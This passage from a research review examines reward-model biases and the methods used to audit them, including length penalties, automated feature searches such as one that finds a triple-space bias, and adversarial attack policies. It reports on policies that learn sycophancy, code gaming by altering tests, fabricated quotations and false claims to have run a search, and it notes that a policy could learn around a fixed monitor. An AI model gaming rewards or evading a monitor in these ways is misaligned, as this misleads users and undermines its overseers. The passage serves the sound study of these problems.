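The penalty shortened responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called it a success. But the policies trained with λ = 8 got far more trivia questions wrong, and their stated confidence rose slightly. The policies trained without a penalty showed none of this damage, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it. The changes at λ = 8 were statistically significant, but the loss of accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52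 for TriviaQA. The changes at λ = 4 were borderline significant or not significant.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' existing tendency to favour confident answers over hedged ones. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that growth came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. They did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the rise in confidence, and they did not measure refusals. Pressure to be brief may instead have made the policy worse at recalling facts, which would be closer to overcorrection.

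The experiment also fits the theory only loosely. The researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating the reward model's reliance on length. They measured confidence and accuracy on trivia questions, although the training prompts were general instructions. They used one small policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some further evidence for this. They used a length penalty of the same form with three other language models and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, which the penalty did not target. However, they showed this with examples and did not compare the refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

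A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But in the training experiment, the rate at which policies abandoned correct answers did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model already abandoned them so often that the rate had little room to rise.

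### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the typical score at each length from responses of similar length, then subtract it from the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's last-layer activations that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and remove that direction before the model calculates its score.

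For each prompt, the reward models chose the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the responses to all AlpacaEval prompts, Huang and colleagues' calibration seemed to work very well. The average correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

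But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. To see how this can happen, suppose that responses to one prompt average 100 tokens and score 1 point, responses to another average 300 tokens and score 3 points, and length makes no difference within either prompt. In the pooled data, scores rise by 1 point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that trend removes the pooled correlation but creates a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens within each prompt.

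The table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval and the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the response chosen by the corrected reward model to the one chosen by the original. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After Fein and colleagues' correction | After Huang and colleagues' calibration | Win rate, Fein and colleagues | Win rate, Huang and colleagues |
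|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The calibration turned a preference for long responses into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. On GSM8K it shifted preferences the other way, leaving all five reward models favouring longer answers. It also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in choosing correct answers there from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' correction reduced the within-prompt correlation in every model on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate in four, but the AllenAI model did worse with it than with the calibration.

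These results are good evidence that a correction can pass its own test and still fail under selection. They don't show substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues measured no feature other than length in this experiment. Estimating the effect of length within prompts is a simple way to fix part of the problem. Most of the changes in win rate are small, and the win rate can shift with response length despite the adjustment.

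Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the re-test and one of the two corrections. They ran the other correction at its default strength on every reward model, as its inventors had done, although the inventors reported a better result on RewardBench at a higher strength. The comparison of the two corrections is therefore less convincing than the finding that pooled and within-prompt correlations can disagree.

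### What 30 published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and found none that reported enough to show that its correction worked without side effects. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these corrections, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, comes from the re-test. Another 12 measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not report changes across a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the correction changed the policy's true reward.

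Many of these corrections may have worked, but the measurements published in the surveyed work aren't enough to distinguish a clean success from the alternatives. The missing measurements are often the most relevant. For example, no work in the survey measured the optimised policy's confidence, even though length corrections are common and shorter answers leave less room for hedging.

Correcting several biases together leaves fewer features for a policy to exploit. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida identify neurons whose activity is strongly correlated with chosen biases and suppress those neurons' signals when the reward model calculates a score. But they still have to choose the biases in advance. Lamparth and colleagues' theory also applies to corrections of several features, so passing the audit on every listed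 feature doesn't prove that the correction succeeded either.

### The coverage problem returns

The positive theorem requires a stated set of spurious features, so its guarantee covers only that set. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result certifies "no substitution within the measured panel" and that a policy can still exploit features outside the panel.

Suppose that developers correct a length bias and track confidence and sycophancy for side effects. Shorter responses raise the true reward by 0.5 points, but the policy also starts to invent quotations, which lowers it by 0.3 points. The developers measure a net gain of 0.2 and see no change in confidence or sycophancy, so they record a success without side effects. If the invented quotations lowered the true reward by 0.8 points instead, the developers would measure a net loss of 0.3 and record an overcorrection. They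 might then weaken the length correction, which was working, and leave the quotation exploit in place.

Measuring true reward is the only part of this procedure that doesn't need a list. It can reveal a net loss even if nobody can name the cause, as long as the judge recognises the harm. A judge who doesn't check sources would miss the invented quotations, and the developers would again record a success. Lamparth and colleagues also track only changes in averages, so a policy that became overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history would appear unchanged.

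Developers usually correct reward models in rounds, and a bias that appears after one correction can become the target of the next. But a feature is added to the list only after somebody notices it. Lamparth and colleagues suggest using automated searches to extend the list sooner. Those searches normally test the reward model on audit responses, so developers would still have to measure each new feature in the optimised policy's responses.

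## How can an audit look for features that nobody listed?

An auditor can have a language model read responses alongside their scores, guess what the reward model rewards, and test each guess with counterfactual pairs. Wang and colleagues automated this process and ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues had also audited with a fixed suite. They found, among other things, that this reward model often scores a political answer higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one, a feature that few auditors would think to list.

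The search needs only the reward model's scores, so an outside auditor could run it without access to the weights or the training data.

### From scored responses to candidate features

Wang and colleagues search one topic at a time, because a reward model may favour a feature only in some topics. They wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, medical advice and belief in conspiracy theories, and had language models invent user prompts for each. The search then works as follows:

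1. Six open-weight language models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that might explain the order.
3. A language model groups proposals that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group, for a starting set of about 64.
4. GPT-5-mini adds each feature to sampled answers, which gives the feature's average effect on the score, R(A). For features that pass a first filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two versions, which gives J(A), the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the feature.
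5. The search keeps about 16 features that combine a high R(A) with a low J(A).
6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the variations and survivors return to step 4.

After five rounds of testing, about ten features per topic remain.

Wang and colleagues leave reward models out of the prompt in step 2 to avoid proposals that merely repeat biases from the language model's training data. They also reverse the scores, so that the answers with the highest reward appear to have the lowest, and ask for features that are common among the answers that appear to score low. This makes the language model more likely to look for faults.

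In step 5, the search keeps the features closest to the Pareto frontier. A feature is on this frontier if no other candidate beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The filters before this step remove at most 40% of the candidates for a low R(A) and at most 30% for a high J(A), so a feature that the reward model penalises can survive a round if the judge dislikes it strongly enough.

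### How a typing error led to triple spaces

The triple-space bias depended on this leniency. One of the sampled answers about politics happened to contain a typing error, and the language model proposed typing errors as a feature. The table follows the line of variations from there:

| Step | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
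| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from word to word | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one after each word | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only features with a positive R(A) would have stopped there. But the judge almost never preferred the versions with errors, which kept the two features near the frontier. The third feature changed the spacing instead of the words, and the reward model favoured it.

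Each score in the table comes from a small batch of prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. On a separate test set, triple spaces raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on which language model did the rewriting. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of the same feature, triple spaces, in all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and was clearly positive in 11 topics and clearly negative in 7. The average over all 20 is only about +0.07, so an auditor who thought to test triple spaces, but used an even mixture of these topics, would probably have recorded no effect.

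These measurements also suggest that the search can miss a bias in a topic it covers. The published results list triple spaces only under politics, although the effect is larger for conspiracy theories and for questions about the model's consciousness (+2.31). The search may not have proposed the feature for those topics, since the feature came from a single typing error, or the researchers may have removed it as a duplicate.

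### Seventeen candidates, ten confirmed

A search that tests 320 features per topic will find some that look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the features that passed the search on new prompts with three rewriters, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They kept features with a positive R(A) and a J(A) below 0.5, both statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. They then removed duplicates and features they did not think people would mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

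The final test used another set of unseen prompts and required an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one of them had made some unintended change. Each rewriter gives its own p-value, and the combined value is:

```
p = 17 × 2 × (second-smallest of the three p-values)
```

The factor of 17 corrects for the number of candidates. A candidate counts as a confirmed bias if p is below 0.01 for both the reward model's preference and the judge's.

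The two-rewriter rule made a difference. For TikTok ideas, long bullet points raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini added them, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other rewriters. The average of 2.54 looks impressive, but the feature failed. Ten of the 17 candidates passed both tests, and they come from five topics. Here are six of them, with the range across rewriters:

| Topic | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
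|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Politics | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
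| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The last feature is the most worrying. In one published example, a user asks how to sneak into a concert. The rewritten answer still refuses, but then lists the behaviour that gives people away, which helps someone who wants to sneak in unnoticed. The suggestion to see a mental health professional is more debatable, because some readers would find it kind and others condescending.

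After the search found the uncited quotation, Wang and colleagues used it as a clue to write a broader feature by hand. That feature was the presence of fabricated details about a fictitious event, and it had the effect of 2.52 points reported earlier. A person who understands a narrow finding can sometimes generalise it faster than more rounds of mutation would.

Some of the effect sizes are less reliable than the finding that the biases exist. GPT-5-mini did all the rewriting during the search, and on the final test it gave the largest effect of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates. This would be expected if the search favoured features that GPT-5-mini happened to add in a high-scoring way. To save money, the researchers also compared each rewritten answer with the original instead of a second rewrite, so the side effects of rewriting don't cancel out as they do in Reber and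 colleagues' method. This shortcut assumes that the original lacks the feature. However, 33% of the originals already contained the feature behind one confirmed bias, praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism, so its measured effect is probably too small.

The ten confirmed biases show that one reward model has exploits of this kind, but not how many others the search missed. That number depends on the samples, the way the search describes features, the judge and the budget.

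### Features that the samples don't contain

To study what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted three biases that a program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. They used two copies of one reward model in place of the reward model and the judge. When a response had the planted feature, they raised its score from one copy by a fixed amount and lowered its score from the other by the same amount. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effects of all other features. They then checked whether the language model in step 2 proposed the planted feature.

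It could do so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues infer that the language model also proposes features that don't separate high scores from low ones. This helps because later tests can discard a bad feature but can't recover one the model didn't propose.

The feature's frequency in the sampled responses mattered much more. The language model proposed the feature most often when a substantial share of responses had it and a substantial share did not, and seldom proposed it when almost none or almost all had it.

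Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias. That is reasonable, but their test provides little evidence about unfamiliar biases. A language model has read a great deal about lists and headers, and would find them easier to notice and name than an odd pattern that nobody has described. The test also covers only the proposal step, not the rounds of mutation that follow. Each data point comes from ten trials, so five successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76% for the success rate.

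A search also samples far less text than training does. If it collects 8 responses to each of 16 prompts, or 128 in total, a feature that occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses has a 12% chance of appearing at least once, and the language model would still have to detect it. In the GRPO runs described earlier, the same feature would appear about 100 times.

Mutation partly makes up for this. Five of the 17 candidate features, including triple spaces and a closing "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses, to the precision reported, so they had to come from mutation. But each mutation starts from a feature that an earlier round kept. Without the one answer that contained a typing error, the search might never have reached triple spaces. Auditors can get more of the relevant responses by sampling from more models and topics, or from a policy already trained against the reward model.

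### Features that the search can't describe

Wang and colleagues describe features in ordinary words, which can cover tone, content and combinations. The uncited quotation, for example, combines a quotation, a named source and the lack of a citation, so a grid of single features would not include it. However, the search discourages features that require major changes to a response, because a rewriter couldn't make those changes and hold everything else constant. It is therefore poorly suited to finding a reward for answering an easier question than the one asked, or for a persuasive argument with a flaw running through it.

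Code can describe features more exactly. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes each feature as a single line of code that returns true or false for any text. The paper mainly studies text classifiers that rely on superficial patterns. The language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, and a program checks the code and merges patterns that match mostly the same texts. *UNMASK* keeps a pattern if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation.

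An association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses the pattern, so Ravuru and Srivastava then edited the pattern out of examples and measured the change in the classifier's prediction. They tested ten patterns on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the pattern had the expected effect for nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. One of the ten had an odds ratio of about 10 in the data, yet neither model relied on it.

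They also roughly test recall on features that nobody had planted. In a dataset of toxic comments, human annotators had marked mentions of eight demographic identities. Without seeing these annotations, the search found patterns for six of them but missed "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words found none, because its top ten words were all insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the discovery stages to RewardBench 2, which contains preferred and rejected responses in six categories. They found that preference was associated with length, list items and headers, and very strongly with apologetic refusals in the safety category. They describe these associations as known reward model biases, but they did not test a reward model, and an association in the benchmark may be legitimate. If refusing is the right response to most of the safety prompts, for example, refusals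 should predict which response people prefer. In their own experiment with film reviews, several words strongly predicted the label, but none passed the causal test.

In the category for precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't tell whether this category has no superficial patterns or has patterns that their code can't express. One line of code can detect triple spaces, but not a patronising tone or an invented fact. Every search that finds nothing has the same ambiguity, although it is easier to see when the descriptions have such a strict form.

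With a sparse autoencoder, auditors don't have to choose the features in advance. This is a network that learns a large dictionary of entries and expresses another model's internal activations as combinations of a few of them. Each entry is a candidate feature, even if nobody has a word for it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) applies this approach to preference data, and Wang and colleagues cite it as complementary to their own search.

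People still need a description of a feature before they can decide whether it is bad. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around such a dictionary, but it had too many entries to interpret by hand. They had GPT-4o read the texts that activated an entry and write a description. One entry responded to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respect. An audit that relies on these descriptions is again limited by what a language model can notice and put into words.

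There is still little evidence that this approach finds unknown biases. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Riggs and Brinkmann express low confidence in an unsupervised search with their implementation, which had not found all the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues also searched for undesirable dictionary entries that raise the score. This worked less well than their main method, but they still consider it viable.

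The dictionaries have been more useful for repairing a bias that the auditor can already name. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of responses with different styles to identify the entries related to style. Suppressing those entries raised accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. But they had to choose style as the target before building the pairs.

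### Features that the judge doesn't object to

A search can use the reward model alone to establish that a feature raises the score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. They counted an explanation as good if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it, then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests.

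For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. The share was 36% for GPT-4o without such training and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed set of features. Open-ended descriptions therefore explained individual scores better than a fixed list did, although more than half of the best explainer's descriptions failed at least one test.

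He and colleagues used their explainer on 50 pairs of responses and identified six possible exploits, including padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details and unsupported confidence ranges. Most of these resemble familiar biases, perhaps partly because the researchers had added two datasets of known reward hacks to the explainer's training data to improve coverage. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concealed the purpose of the search from their language model.

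Fine-tuning a reward model on examples of the six exploits raised its score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the exploits accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain. The benchmark tests only the reward model, so it can't show whether a policy would switch to another exploit.

To call a feature an exploit, someone must also decide that it doesn't deserve the extra score, which the score changes alone can't show. For example, adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast improves it if the writer has grounds for the range, but is deceptive if not. He et al. used a language model to help with this decision.

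One of Wang and colleagues' 17 candidate features suggests how a judge can fail. The feature is a false claim to have run a search, followed by the supposed findings. A careful reader who knew that no search had taken place would reject it, but the judge preferred the version with this claim in 56% of pairs from one rewriter, 46% from another and 34% from the third. The candidate failed both the judge's test and the reward model's. If both the judge and the reward model favor a fault, the audit's search will tend to discard it in the first round, before any person sees it. This is most likely for faults that make an answer look better, which are also the ones that training gives a policy the strongest incentive to learn.

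The rule that J(A) must be below 0.5 also excludes features that are merely useless. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, while the judge preferred neither version (J(A) = 0.5). Under the looser definition of reward hacking, this is still a hack, because it raises the score without improving the answer. At β = 0.5, that advantage would multiply the odds of the phrase by about 6. The phrase does little harm, but an auditor who wants to know what a policy will learn should report such features separately rather than drop them.

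### What a larger budget buys

The judge is the main expense in Wang and colleagues' search, so they limited their experiments to the Skywork-V2 family. A larger budget would allow more topics and samples, and would let the search detect smaller effects. With 17 candidates, a bias passes the final test only if its effect is at least 3.4 standard errors above zero with two of the rewriters. If the standard error is 0.15 points, which is typical of the political topic, the effect has to be at least about 0.5 points. A slightly smaller bias could easily go unconfirmed, yet at β = 0.2 an advantage of 0.5 points multiplies a feature's odds by about 12.

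It is less clear how auditors should divide a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of testing 320 features per topic: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, or a single round with all 320. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, on a measure that is higher for strong biases and gives less credit for similar ones. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any features that passed validation. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

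Results from another field give a reason for caution. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied searches in which a language model repeatedly improves a computer program. Each attempt used about six times as many tokens as writing a new program from scratch, because the prompt included earlier programs. When both methods had the same number of tokens, repeated improvement beat writing new programs from scratch by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it won by 23–28%. Oved and colleagues describe these margins as lower bounds because the repeated-improvement searches were still making progress when compared.

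This doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result. Much of their cost comes from judging pairs, which a search has to do however it obtained the feature, so the difference in cost per attempt is probably smaller. Oved and colleagues also found that repeated improvement is worthwhile when a task rewards a long series of small changes, and the path from typing errors to triple spaces looks like such a series. But nobody has compared the two strategies for finding reward model biases at equal cost, so an auditor has little basis for preferring more rounds to more samples.

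More searching also turns up more mistakes in the tests themselves. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, the highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions it was supposed to handle, which earned it about five times the score of the best independent attempt. A search for biases could exploit its own tests in a similar way, by selecting features that the judge wrongly marks down or that a rewriter adds clumsily. Fresh test prompts can correct for lucky scores and additional rewriters can expose clumsy edits, but a person has to read the pairs to catch mistakes that the judge makes consistently.

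## Can an optimising policy serve as the auditor?

Auditors can also run the kind of optimisation developers will use in training and read what the policy writes. They can run the planned training on a small scale, or change the objective to reward the policy specifically for bad responses that score highly.

A search over described features can test only what a language model has put into words, but an optimising policy needs no descriptions. If triple spaces raise the score and sometimes appear in the policy's responses, training can make them more common even if no one has thought of them. The auditor receives only high-scoring responses, however, with no explanation of their scores. Someone still has to notice what is wrong with the responses and work out which of their many properties raised the score, usually by building counterfactual pairs.

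### Attacking where two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the attacking policy this reward:

```
attack reward  =  r₁(x,y) − λ · r₂(x,y)    if r₁(x,y) > T(x)
               =  r₁(x,y) − C              otherwise
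```

r₁ is the score from the target and r₂ is the score from a second reward model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. C ensures that the reward on the second line is always lower than the reward on the first. With λ = 10, gibberish that scores 1.5 from the target and −2 from the second model gets a reward of 21.5, while a good answer that scores 1 from both gets −9.

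The method treats strong disagreement as a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a gold reward model as the true reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses, so it is a useful sign only when it is large.

In the same controlled setting, they trained two reward models on the same data with different random seeds and attacked one of them, the target. For all 128 held-out prompts, the attack found a response that the target scored above average and the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. A policy trained against the target in the ordinary way produced such a response for only 1.3% of prompts, even after three times the number of training steps that gave the best performance.

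They then attacked three leading reward models, starting each time from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above a comparison response but a judge preferred the comparison:

| Target | Adv-RM success (human judges) | Adv-RM success (Llama 405B as judge) | Ordinary over-optimisation (human judges) | Example of what scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
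| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

The low success rates for ordinary over-optimisation suggest that a short trial run of optimisation may miss reward hacks. In the controlled setting, Bukharin and colleagues found that over-optimised policies often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

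The choice of judge can also change the result. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Llama 405B's test was stricter because it had to prefer the same response in both presentation orders, but Bukharin and colleagues also warn that adversarial responses may fool it.

The three reward models had different faults, and attacks on one worked weakly or not at all on the others. An auditor therefore can't assume that exploits from one reward model make a good test list for another.

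The attack reward doesn't penalise distance from the starting policy, so the attacker may write text that a policy under a KL penalty would never produce. There is still some evidence that the exploits it finds matter for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacking policy's responses to the preference data as rejected examples, without having to name the exploits first, and trained a new reward model. Policies trained against it kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. However, a baseline that used random responses to other prompts as extra training examples also did well, so part of the benefit may come from training the reward model on more unusual text of any kind.

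Bukharin and colleagues did not hold out a type of exploit. Their ordinary training runs come closest to such a test, because the policies in those runs could exploit anything, but the judges' scores don't show which exploits remained. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial responses made the resulting policies worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. Two rounds of the procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

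### Steering by the reward model's own scores

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without the second reward model. They start from a policy that should write bad responses, because they trained it on preference data with the labels reversed, and steer it one token at a time:

1. The policy proposes its k most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each token added.
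3. The procedure keeps the token with the best score, with an adjustment for fluency, and repeats.

To find the opposite error, good responses with low scores, they start from an ordinary policy and choose the tokens that lower the score.

This approach assumes that the response stays bad while its score rises. But reward models often score responses correctly, so steering towards a high score could produce a better response. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore asked GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 whether the responses still belonged to the intended class. Another limitation is that the reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished text are only a rough guide.

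The method, which is guided by the reward model's own scores, was tested on reward models built from Mistral 7B, using two datasets about helpfulness and safety. For good responses with low scores, it beat both random edits and a method that prompts a language model to change named attributes. For bad responses with high scores, which are the exploits an auditor cares about most, it did only about as well as those two methods.

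The study includes a partial test on faults that the search was not designed to produce. Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model found easiest, kept the variants that it ranked wrongly, and retrained it on them with the correct labels. They then used another language model to add padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings to test responses. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than conventional ones. This suggests that the retraining helps with more than the exact examples found. However, all four changes are familiar, and some of the discovered failures may already have contained them.

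### A policy that attacks and a network that detects

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a policy that tries to raise its score without detection. The Auditor is a small network that reads the activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer and estimates the probability, A, that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises:

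```
r(x,y) + 0.5 · log A(x,y) − 0.1 · (KL divergence from the starting policy)
```

The middle term subtracts 0.05 points from the Hacker's reward if the Auditor gives a response a 90% chance of being genuine, and 2.3 points if it gives a 1% chance. The Hacker therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on those. The last term discourages the Hacker from writing nonsense.

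The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring response from the Hacker may just be good. Beigi and colleagues select examples with a suspicion score, (1 − C) · G. G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the one people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected response in the same way as the preferred response does.

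Suppose that the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one 0 and the Hacker's 5, so that G = 1.5. The suspicion score is then 0.15 if C = 0.9 and 1.2 if C = 0.2. If the preference data favours a fault, an exploit of that fault can have a high C and so receive a low suspicion score. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may need other methods.

The Auditor detects differences that the scores don't show. On 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with nearly equal average scores (0.91 and 0.89), its estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

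This is the only one of the three attack methods that researchers tested on whole types of exploit left out of training. The types were sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which a policy hard-codes expected outputs or alters the tests. The Auditor's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.84 on the type it had trained on, and 0.75 to 0.77 when an Auditor trained on sycophancy judged length, or the reverse. When an Auditor trained on code gaming judged another type, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

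A Hacker trained only on code gaming also became sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. An attack in one area can therefore expose problems in another. But all three types of hack were already known, and the researchers had a measure for each. If the Hacker had found a fourth type, they could have missed it.

Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor in training by multiplying each score by A² or A³. With A², a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only with positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction between 0 and 1 raises it.

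Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, but with the Auditor the rate reached only 36.4%. An Auditor trained on one type of reward hacking helped less with another. Training it on sycophancy lowered the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training it on code gaming lowered that rate to 19.6%.

The Auditor stays fixed during this final training and misses 5% to 9% of known exploits. If those misses follow a pattern, a policy could learn it, just as it could learn that a monitor always accepts a reassuring explanation. The measured exploits stayed rare in these runs, but longer training or a stronger policy might change that.

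### Errors that every reward model shares

Adv-RM uses a second reward model to expose the target's mistakes. Developers apply the same idea as a defence when they average the scores of several reward models in an ensemble. Both methods depend on the models making different mistakes.

Suppose that one of five reward models adds 2 points for a made-up quotation. Averaging the five scores reduces the bonus to 0.4 points, so at β = 0.2 the odds of the quotation grow by a factor of about 7, instead of the 22,000 that the full 2 points would produce. If all five models add the 2 points, averaging doesn't reduce the bonus, and the odds grow by the full factor of 22,000. The models also agree on the bonus, so comparing their scores gives no warning.

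Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a bad response if every reward model overrates it. Their formula makes this problem worse by steering the attacker away from such responses, since the attacker's reward falls as the shared error grows. With λ = 10, a response that both models wrongly score at 3 gives the attacker a reward of −27, compared with −9 for a good answer that both score at 1.

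Models that learn from the same preferences are likely to share errors. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, an ensemble reduced the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 49.8%, which removed only about half of the increase from reinforcement learning. Adv-RM reduced the rate to 47.6%. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's remaining weakness to biases that both reward models learned from the same data, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

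Using reward models from different developers should help, but it doesn't guarantee different errors. The five reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit came from three developers, yet all five penalised hedged answers. An attack based on disagreement among them could easily miss a reward for false confidence.

The judge can also share the error. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to praise itself in the CHERRL environment. It scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5 against 8.5, so an auditor with only that evaluator would have recorded an improvement. The researchers suggest that the evaluator may favour the patterns that hacking produces.

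### Finding when an exploit began

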